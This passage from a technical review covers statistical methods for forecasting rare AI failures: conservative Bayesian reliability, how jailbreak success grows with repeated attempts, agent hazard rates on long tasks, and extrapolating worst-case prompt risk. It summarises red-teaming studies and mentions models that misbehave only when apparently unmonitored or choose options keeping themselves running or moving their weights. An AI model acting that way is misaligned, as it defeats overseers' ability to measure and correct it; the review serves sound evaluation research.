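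In a repeat of the simulation with ten times as many trials, HIP-LLM's reported medians fall below its own 90% intervals for two of the three usage profiles. That is impossible, so those results must contain an error. The experiments therefore illustrate how HIP-LLM works but don't show that it is more accurate. They also don't test the method on rare failures, because the models involved fail on 10% to 60% of questions, and a few thousand trials are plenty to measure rates that high.

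### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference reports the worst answer from a set of priors rather than the whole range of answers. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who can defend a few statements about the failure rate but not a complete prior. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with those statements, updates each on the test results, and keeps the lowest resulting probability that future use will be free of failures.

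Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system never fails in some specified way, and has no defensible belief about its failure rate if it does. The system then completes 1,000 uses without a failure. If a flawed system would have failure rate x, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)^(1000 + m)] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − x)^1000].

The assessor looks for the value of x that minimizes this. Spreading the flawed half of the prior over several rates can't give a lower answer, because the result would be a weighted average of the answers for the individual rates.

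For the next 1,000 uses, the worst failure rate is about 1 in 1,135. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a much lower rate would probably not fail in the next 1,000 uses. A system with the worst rate has a 41% chance of passing the test, so a pass lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 50% to 29%. If it is flawed, it has a 59% chance of failing in the next 1,000 uses. Multiplying 29% by 59% gives about a 17% chance that a system that passed the test will fail in that period.

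The worst rate changes with the length of the forecast.

| Future uses, after 1,000 clean ones | Worst failure rate | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 820 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,135 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 49.8% |

The clean test provides almost no reassurance about the next million uses. A system that fails once in 130,000 uses would pass the test more than 99% of the time and would almost certainly fail during those million uses. The worst-case chance of failure is therefore still nearly 50%, which was the chance before the test that the system was flawed.

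In this example, the answer depends only on the ratio of future uses to past ones. After a million clean uses, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next million is again 17%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 27 million clean uses. Forecasting only a short way ahead keeps the ratio small, which is one argument for releasing a system in stages.

A more ordinary prior gives a much lower forecast. If the assessor spreads the flawed half of the prior evenly over all failure rates from zero to one, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is only 0.1%. This even spread implies that almost any flawed system would have failed the test, even though it seems neutral. The worst-case prior does not make that unsupported assumption.

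An assessor may be able to say more, such as how probable it is that the failure rate lies in each of several intervals. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior then puts each interval's probability at a single point in that interval. If there have been no failures, this is the point closest to the most damaging rate, which was 1 in 1,135 in the 1,000-use forecast.

They also measure how many more tests an assessor needs when the rest of the prior is left unspecified. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior with those three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 clean tests. If one test fails, the required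 totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

The worked example also assumes that a system might never fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* treats this as a real possibility for a simple nuclear protection system but not for autonomous vehicles, which depend on imperfect machine learning. The assumption is equally hard to defend for most language model failures. It is more plausible for a failure that the surrounding system prevents, such as a chatbot wrongly issuing a refund when it has no access to payments.

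For many forecasts, it makes little difference whether the failure rate is extremely low or exactly zero. If an assessor is 50% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, rather than 50% confident that it is exactly zero, the chance of a failure in a million uses rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The difference matters when the tests might not be independent.

### Tests that may be correlated

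All the worst-case calculations above assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor suspects positive correlation between tests, a long run of tests without a failure can lower the assessor's confidence.

Suppose the assessor wants to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses and is already fairly confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent, the system has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, but only a 0.005% chance of passing a million. If the rate is just above 1 in 10,000 but every test has the same result as the first, the system has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A long enough record without failures therefore favours the second possibility, in which the system is worse.

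Even a small probability that tests are correlated can greatly weaken a reliability claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example in which a system that can't be fault-free passes all 100,000 of its tests. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. A prior probability of only 0.35% that the tests are positively correlated raises that limit to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

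If the system might be fault-free, confidence doesn't collapse, because a fault-free system also passes every test. But confidence may never reach certainty. With a 70% prior chance that the system is fault-free and a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, the assessor's worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%, because more passed tests can't show whether the system is fault-free or the tests always give the same result.

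A few failures can help the assessor, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. A run of passes after that can restore confidence, but it may have to be very long. Suspecting negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, has almost no effect on how much confidence the assessor can draw from a clean record.

In practice, the suspicion is usually about the test itself, and a developer can check some of it directly. If the worry is that the grader misses failures, the developer can test the grader on outputs already known to be harmful. This would address that worry better than scoring another 100,000 prompts with the same grader.

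HIP-LLM doesn't model this kind of correlation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined memory by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, then represented its effect by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. The posterior curves moved smoothly. This shows the effect of memory changing the average success rate, but not the effect of failures coming in clusters.

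### Records that leave out important details

Real operational data can also mislead if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving vehicle's monitor, which decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that a failure occurred.

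In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a strict accuracy target and needs 95% confidence in a weaker one. If there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of decisions with either kind of log, so the missing detail doesn't matter.

After a single failure, whether the assessor can regain confidence can depend on whether the log records the type of failure. The worst-case prior places all of the assessor's 90% confidence that the monitor meets the target on a tiny failure rate consisting entirely of missed dangers. A recorded false alarm rules out that possibility, so confidence falls to zero and no amount of clean use can restore it. If the log doesn't give the type, the failure could have been a missed danger, so the assessor can regain confidence after enough clean use.

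An assessor with the vaguer log can therefore make the more optimistic claim, even though both calculations use a worst-case prior. With the detailed log, confidence can also recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. AI incident records could likewise lead to unduly optimistic claims if they list "policy violations" without specifying whether a model gave dangerous instructions or was merely rude.

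### Whether worst-case priors are too pessimistic

Suppose the system in the worked example fails once in a million uses. The failure shows that the system is not perfect, and the assessor has stated no other belief, so the worst-case probability that the next use succeeds is zero. That seems absurd for a system that has just succeeded 999,999 times.

Salako and Muhammad consider this objection and call it misguided. The calculation can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and the data allow. Anyone who finds the result absurd must hold a further belief about the failure rate, which they can state and defend. To avoid a worst case of zero after a failure, the assessor needs strong evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

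This reply explains the result but doesn't make it useful for comparing systems. In the worked example, the worst-case chance of failing in the next million uses is 49.8% for a system with 1,000 clean uses and 48.4% for one with 10,000. These figures are nearly the same, though most developers would strongly prefer the second system.

The method is better suited to a yes-or-no decision. The assessor sets a minimum acceptable probability of operating without failure in advance and accepts the system only if the worst-case probability meets it. If it doesn't, the assessor can work out which additional belief would change the decision.

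Suppose the system has completed 100,000 clean uses. Without any further beliefs, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next million is 40%. If the assessor can also justify the claim that any flaw would cause a failure at least once in 10,000 uses, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Checking the claim would then deserve far more effort than further testing. The claim might be reasonable for a coding error that affects a common type of request, but not for a model that misbehaves only on rare prompts or when its inputs strongly indicate that it is unmonitored. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such partial beliefs strongly influence the result when reliability targets are extremely demanding.

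Worst-case answers to different questions also can't be combined into a single forecast. The 17% figure for the next 1,000 uses is based on a flawed system that fails once in 1,135 uses, while the 49.8% figure for the next million is based on one that fails once in 130,000, and no single prior gives both figures. A developer who wants to weigh the expected harm of a release against its benefits therefore has to choose one prior, or compare the options under each prior that seems defensible.

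## Experiments on repeated attempts and long tasks

A single model has only one overall failure rate, which is not enough data to check the shape of a prior, but it has a separate rate for every prompt. Researchers can measure a prompt's elicitation probability by running it thousands of times, and doing this for a hundred prompts reveals much of the mixing distribution. They have done so with maths problems, where a "success" is an answer that a grader judges correct, and with harmful requests, where it is an answer that a grader judges harmful.

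### Exponential for each task, a power law for the average

If a task succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it remains unsolved after N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. The average of this chance over many tasks falls much more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference using two existing data sets. In one, seven small Pythia language models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition maths problems from the MATH data set. In the other, testers tried to jailbreak seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on 159 HarmBench prompts, stopping at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

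The curves for individual tasks were exponential, but this is weak confirmation. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated each curve from the task's total number of successes, with a formula that gives a nearly exponential curve whatever the data. The averages are more informative. For every model but one, the success rate at N attempts closely followed

−log(success rate) ≈ A · N^(−α).

Once most tasks are solved, the left side nearly equals the share still unsolved, so the unsolved share falls as a power of N.

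As with long failure-free runs, the exponent α depends on the density of p near zero. If that density is c · p^(α − 1), the unsolved share for large N is approximately

∫ c · p^(α − 1) · e^(−Np) dp = c · Γ(α) · N^(−α).

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions an average that follows a power law implies a density of this form.

The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest, and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the jailbreaks. With an exponent of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of tasks that remain unsolved.

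The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a weaker model with a thinner tail. All 159 prompts succeeded against it within the limit, so it had no group of prompts with success probabilities close to zero, and the share still refused fell faster than any power law.

The power law can hold only over a limited range. A list of 128 problems gives a sum of 128 exponentials, and once only the hardest problem contributes noticeably to the sum, the average falls exponentially too. If the model cannot solve that problem at all, the average levels off instead. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that selection contributes to the pattern, because benchmark designers include a spread of difficulties and researchers are more likely to write about a striking regularity.

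### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER. Under the beta distribution that it assumes, with parameters α and β, the success rate at a large number of attempts is approximately

1 − C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

They tested three jailbreaking methods against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, with two automatic graders, giving twelve combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and used these to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The version that worked best takes the share of requests still refused after 100 attempts and multiplies it by (100/1,000)^α.

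The baseline treats each request's observed rate as exact, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. This is the same mistake as reporting a failure rate of zero after a test with no failures. On average, the baseline was wrong by 12.04 percentage points and SABER by 1.66, an 86% reduction. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66.

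SABER's forecast was still too optimistic in nine of the twelve combinations, where it was too low by as much as six points. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations. In the two where it clearly failed, the forecasts were still off by no more than about two and a half points.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) independently developed a method similar to SABER in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, using maths, programming and jailbreaking data. They criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the early results on a logarithmic plot. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the true power law may appear only after more attempts than the data cover. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' method of fitting the distribution did better,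 but it put too much weight on very hard tasks and so consistently underestimated the success rate when many attempts were allowed.

Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta-binomial model directly to the counts and take more samples from the hardest tasks, since easy tasks provide little information about the density of success rates near zero. This combination gave the most accurate predictions across their data sets, but on the real data they couldn't separate the benefit of the new sampling rule from that of the new fit. They could check forecasts only up to 10,000 attempts, and they note that developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that.

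These experiments do not show what happens after that many attempts. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a fraction π of requests never succeeds, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, and the rate levels off at 1 − π. A sample of 10,000 attempts cannot distinguish a request that succeeds once in ten million attempts from one that never succeeds.

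### Why a single-attempt score isn't enough

Two models with the same single-attempt score can differ greatly after many attempts. Suppose each solves 10% of a set of tasks on the first attempt. The first model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. After 50 attempts, the first has solved 10% of the tasks and the second about 99.5%.

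Real differences are smaller but still substantial. In the curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the jailbreaking data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both have a single-attempt success rate of 2.6%, but at 100 attempts the rate is 55% for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4o mini.

The ranking of two jailbreaking methods can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that one method (A) succeeded more often than another (B) on a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but B was ahead by 15 attempts. The table uses the beta distributions they fitted to the two methods. Its last column shows what would happen if every request had B's average success probability.

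| Attempts per request | Method A | Method B | Method B with one uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% | practically 100% |

The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75% for A and 93% for B. Method A has a smaller α (0.16, compared with 0.37 for B), so more of its requests are either very easy or nearly hopeless. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite. According to the fitted curves, B would reach 95% after about 6,000 attempts and A after about 20 million. The figure for A is far outside the data, so it mainly shows how sensitive such forecasts are to α.

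The fat tail in these experiments consists of requests that the model keeps refusing, or tasks that it keeps failing to solve. For harmful requests, this tail makes risk grow more slowly than it would under a uniform rate with the same average, as the last two columns show. This is the effect that Jensen's inequality had on the chance of at least one failure. The tail looks alarming only in comparison with the baseline forecast, which assumes that a request with no early success will never succeed.

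Capability evaluations therefore need to state how many attempts each score allows. If a user can easily check answers, for example by running a program's tests, the success rate at 100 attempts may describe what the model can do for that user better than the single-attempt score. Extra attempts help much less when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. An evaluator who runs each task several times can also report how many tasks never succeeded, which a single average doesn't show.

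The slow growth also assumes that someone keeps trying the same request. If each attempt uses a new, randomly drawn request, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average rate and grows as in the last column of the table. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) study whether to keep trying a task, such as a programming problem, or move on to another. When α is below one, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite. Someone who works on each task until it's solved will therefore use most of their attempts on a few very hard tasks, and the number solved grows only as the total number of attempts to the power α. At α = 0.37, making ten times as many attempts solves 2.3 times as many tasks.

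They prove that it's better to try each task once and return to the failures only after trying all the others, because a failed attempt is evidence that a task is hard. With enough tasks, the number solved then grows in proportion to the budget. Under the beta distribution for method B, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is α/(α + β + n). It falls from 15% before any failures to 0.4% after 100, although no request has become any harder.

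### A half-life for AI agents

The same question about hidden differences arises when an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, works on a long task. Failure here usually means not completing the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

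Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. This may be because a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

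Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best-performing model in METR's tests, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From this, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error of METR's 15-minute estimate. The predicted horizon for 99% reliability is only about 51 seconds. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

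Human performance didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's text says 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, rather than every hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but noted that the human data combine people of different ability, which alone could make the hazard appear to fall.

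In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant hazard for agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it is constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. Every model had k < 1, with values clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply when the 50% horizon is the same.

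| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on tasks ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon, if the 50% horizon is one hour | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A falling hazard thus raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The second effect matters more for anyone who needs high reliability. The 0.04 seconds in the last row is an extrapolation far beyond the data, because no task in METR's suite is that short for a human. METR's own log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

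### Easier tasks or safer agents

A falling hazard could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they progress, perhaps because they understand the problem by then. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, just as pooling airplanes with different constant failure rates made their failure rate seem to decline. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, however precisely METR measures it. For any Weibull curve with k below one, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards gives exactly the same curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. If difficulty per minute has the same distribution among short and long tasks, the fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. In a simulation where every task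 had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, which would usually be interpreted as a sign that the agent grows steadily more reliable during a task.

Running the same task more than once helps to separate the explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, two independent runs are as likely to both succeed as one run is to survive a task twice as long, because the total exposure to the hazard is the same. This still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, so the curve for two successes should match the single-run curve at double the length. If the hazard really falls within tasks, the curves match at more than double the length, and if it rises, at less than double. In Zhao's model, the factor is 2^(1/k), where k now describes how the hazard changes within a task.

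The repeated runs in METR's data are evidence for a mixture. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. So tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for a given agent. Zhao also cites fits by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a falling hazard would make the gap larger. In Zhao's model, the measured gap corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means that the hazard rises during a task.

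For someone watching one unfamiliar task, the two explanations lead to similar forecasts. If the agent is known to have made no fatal mistake for an hour, the task is probably one of the easier ones, and the chance of failure in the next minute is lower than it was at the start. The explanations differ on whether to divide long tasks into shorter ones. If hazards fell within tasks with a k of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a ten-hour task 6% of the time but ten separate one-hour tasks in a row only 0.1% of the time, so long uninterrupted runs would be safer. If each task has its own constant hazard, dividing it makes no difference. A developer who relaxed monitoring after the first hour, believing that the agent had become more reliable, would be relying on the explanation that the repeated runs count against.

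### The same steps inside a longer task

Even repeated runs don't test whether the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether an agent finished each task, so interpreting them as a hazard over time requires this assumption. Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of a task usually aren't enough to test it. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, success rates fall faster with task length, but a model without that effect can reproduce the same data.

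Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The open model Qwen3 8B worked through 100 chains, eight times with 24 steps and eight times with the same 24 steps followed by another 24. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version. The effect reappeared in three further experiments with new chains. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in chains of 96 steps than in chains of 48.

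Most of the effect on Qwen3 came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than from asking for more steps. A similar effect appeared when no step depended on the one before, so carried-over mistakes can't fully explain it.

Checkpoints within a run also allow a direct test of whether the hazard falls. If the second half of a 48-step chain were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, it was almost 50 percentage points below that square on average, so the hazard rose during at least some of the chains. The tasks were artificial and the models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's software tasks.

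*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a larger study of agents covering 23,392 runs by ten models, similarly reports that success fell faster with task length than a constant failure rate per step predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where a constant rate would have given 33%. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts, from 76% for short tasks to 51% for long ones, where a single constant rate would have given 34%. Averaging models of different ability hides their individual declines, just as averaging tasks does.

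The same study found that early failures became more common in longer tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% for short tasks to 25% for very long ones. The study treats this as a sign that errors at different steps are correlated. The same pattern would appear if the first subtask were harder as part of a longer task, or if the long tasks began with harder subtasks. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same first subtask in tasks of different lengths, as in Zhao's experiments.

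Hazards can also rise because mistakes go uncorrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence, including 2,518 recorded runs, that agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often couldn't recover from them. It proposes a model in which a mistake first contaminates a run and only later causes it to fail, unless the agent recovers. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing a mistake, and each step after that has a 5% chance of turning the mistake into a failure. The hazard starts at zero and climbs as uncorrected mistakes accumulate. An agent that never recovers has an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. If it has a 50% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, that rises to 77%.

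Much of the evidence for this account is observational, and task difficulty can confound it because hard tasks produce both more first mistakes and more failures afterwards. Experiments that insert a mistake into an agent's history avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses which runs contain the mistake.

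## Experiments on forecasting deployment failures from small evaluations

Suppose one query in 100,000 makes a model fail half the time, and the rest never make it fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, so it will nearly always estimate a failure rate of zero. Yet a million uses will include about ten dangerous queries and produce about five failures. If each use draws a new query, only the average failure rate matters for the total, but that average comes entirely from queries that the test almost certainly missed.

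No measurement on the harmless queries would help in this example, because they provide no evidence that the others exist. Tests of real models often do provide such evidence. Many prompts that a model nearly always refuses still succeed occasionally, some once in a thousand attempts and others once in a million. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how much riskier the worst prompts in a larger deployment will be.

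### Extending a line from the riskiest test queries

The experiments start by measuring the elicitation probability p of each test query. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the model's output probabilities give p in a single computation. Otherwise, p is estimated by repeated sampling.

Each probability then becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between zero and one. A probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.2, and 90% has a score of 2.3.

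The next step is to rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of m queries, a share 1/m scores at least as high as the top query, 2/m at least as high as the next, and so on. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method fits a straight line to the ten points,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. For a deployment of n queries, setting S to 1/n and solving gives

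ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the line passes through p = 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and p = 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in rarity then halves the exponent, so the forecast is 1% for one query in 10,000, 10% for one in 100,000 and 32% for one in a million. If the line is right, a million uses will produce about six failures, four-fifths of them from queries rarer than one in 10,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would have a 0.6% chance of showing a failure.

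Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts. In the example, the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, is 10% for 100,000 queries. The behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, is one in a million for a threshold of 32%. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure, is about 43% for 100,000 queries with one answer each. Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk by drawing probabilities from the test data for ordinary queries and from the line for the riskiest ones.

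### How accurate the forecasts were

To check these forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments that were large enough to contain rare failures but small enough to measure in full. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts intended to make a model give the answer. The researchers divided these prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

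They compared the line with a lognormal fit, which treats the scores as normally distributed and estimates their mean and spread from all the test prompts. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
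| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the riskiest prompt, the line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) on average, and the lognormal fit's by about 240. Underestimates, the more dangerous mistake, made up 34% of the line's forecasts and 72% of the lognormal fit's. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

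Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 uses. They had only 100,000 prompts per question, so they reused some, which slightly understates the true risk in the largest deployments. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt succeeded often.

The last two rows of the table come from a test of power-seeking and other misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, none of them an attack. System prompts are standing instructions that set a model up for an application, such as a sales or medical assistant. The researchers then asked an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one option would give the model power, keep it running or move its weights elsewhere.

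The very small errors for the riskiest system prompt are partly due to easy cases, in which a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned option more likely than not. In the remaining cases, the average error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the lognormal fit. With the model's choices averaged over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it would do in a real task.

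Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. As a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt. However, a few hundred samples can't measure probabilities far below 1%, which require special estimators, so this check covers only behaviours that are fairly easy to provoke.

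They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. This method chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and are several generations old. In the worst-query experiments, the deployments were at most 900 times larger than the tests, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Each set of attack prompts also came from one model following one set of instructions. Real users send much more varied prompts, so their riskiest ones are less likely to lie on a smooth line.

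### A bias towards over-prediction, and when it reverses

About two-thirds of the line's forecasts for harmful instructions were too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026; later retitled *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) shows that the method tends to over-predict even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

The bias comes from the rarity the method assigns to the top scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, it treats the highest score as a one-in-1,000 event, but the true rarity of that score, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. The gap is much smaller for lower ranks, so the method puts the top scores too close together in rarity, which makes the fitted line too steep. Fitting rarity to scores, instead of scores to rarity, makes it steeper still.

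The effect grows as the deployment gets larger relative to the test. When the tail is straight and the deployment is ten times the size of the test, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment about 2.2 times larger than the real one. That factor is 4.6 for a deployment 100 times the size of the test, and 9.6 for one 1,000 times the size. Jones and colleagues had noticed that their overestimates grew as they forecast further.

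The original version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described this bias as favourable to safety. The later version is more cautious, because the bias varies with the number of fitted scores, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail, and so is not a reliable safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail, so a developer can then add a margin of known size.

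The bias can also reverse. Suppose a share ε of queries belongs to a rare, dangerous kind. The chance that a test of M queries contains none of them while a deployment of N contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

In the example that opened this section, this is 99%. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, so the line describes only those. The forecast is too low by the difference between the score of the dangerous kind of query and that of the worst ordinary query, minus any over-prediction from the bias.

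If the test contains only one or two of the dangerous queries, the line can shift a lot. It describes the dangerous kind accurately only if the test contains many more than ten of them. For a kind that makes up one query in 100,000, this takes well over a million test queries, more than the deployment in the example. A developer who can describe the dangerous kind could test it separately and weight the result by its share of use, but this doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

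Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on prompts from real users. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tried eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with tests of only 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These figures don't show whether the forecasts were too low because the tests missed a kind of prompt or because an ordinary tail bends upwards.

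This problem can occur even when test prompts resemble deployment prompts overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. Their proof adds a dangerous kind of query that appears about twice per deployment, which barely changes the population as a whole but can change the worst case by any amount.

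### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the same forecasting method works better on it. They fine-tune it on many sets of prompts. At each step, they divide a set into a small test part and a large deployment part, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test part, and adjust the model to reduce

Σ wⱼ · (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)².

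The weights wⱼ give each factor of ten in deployment size equal importance.

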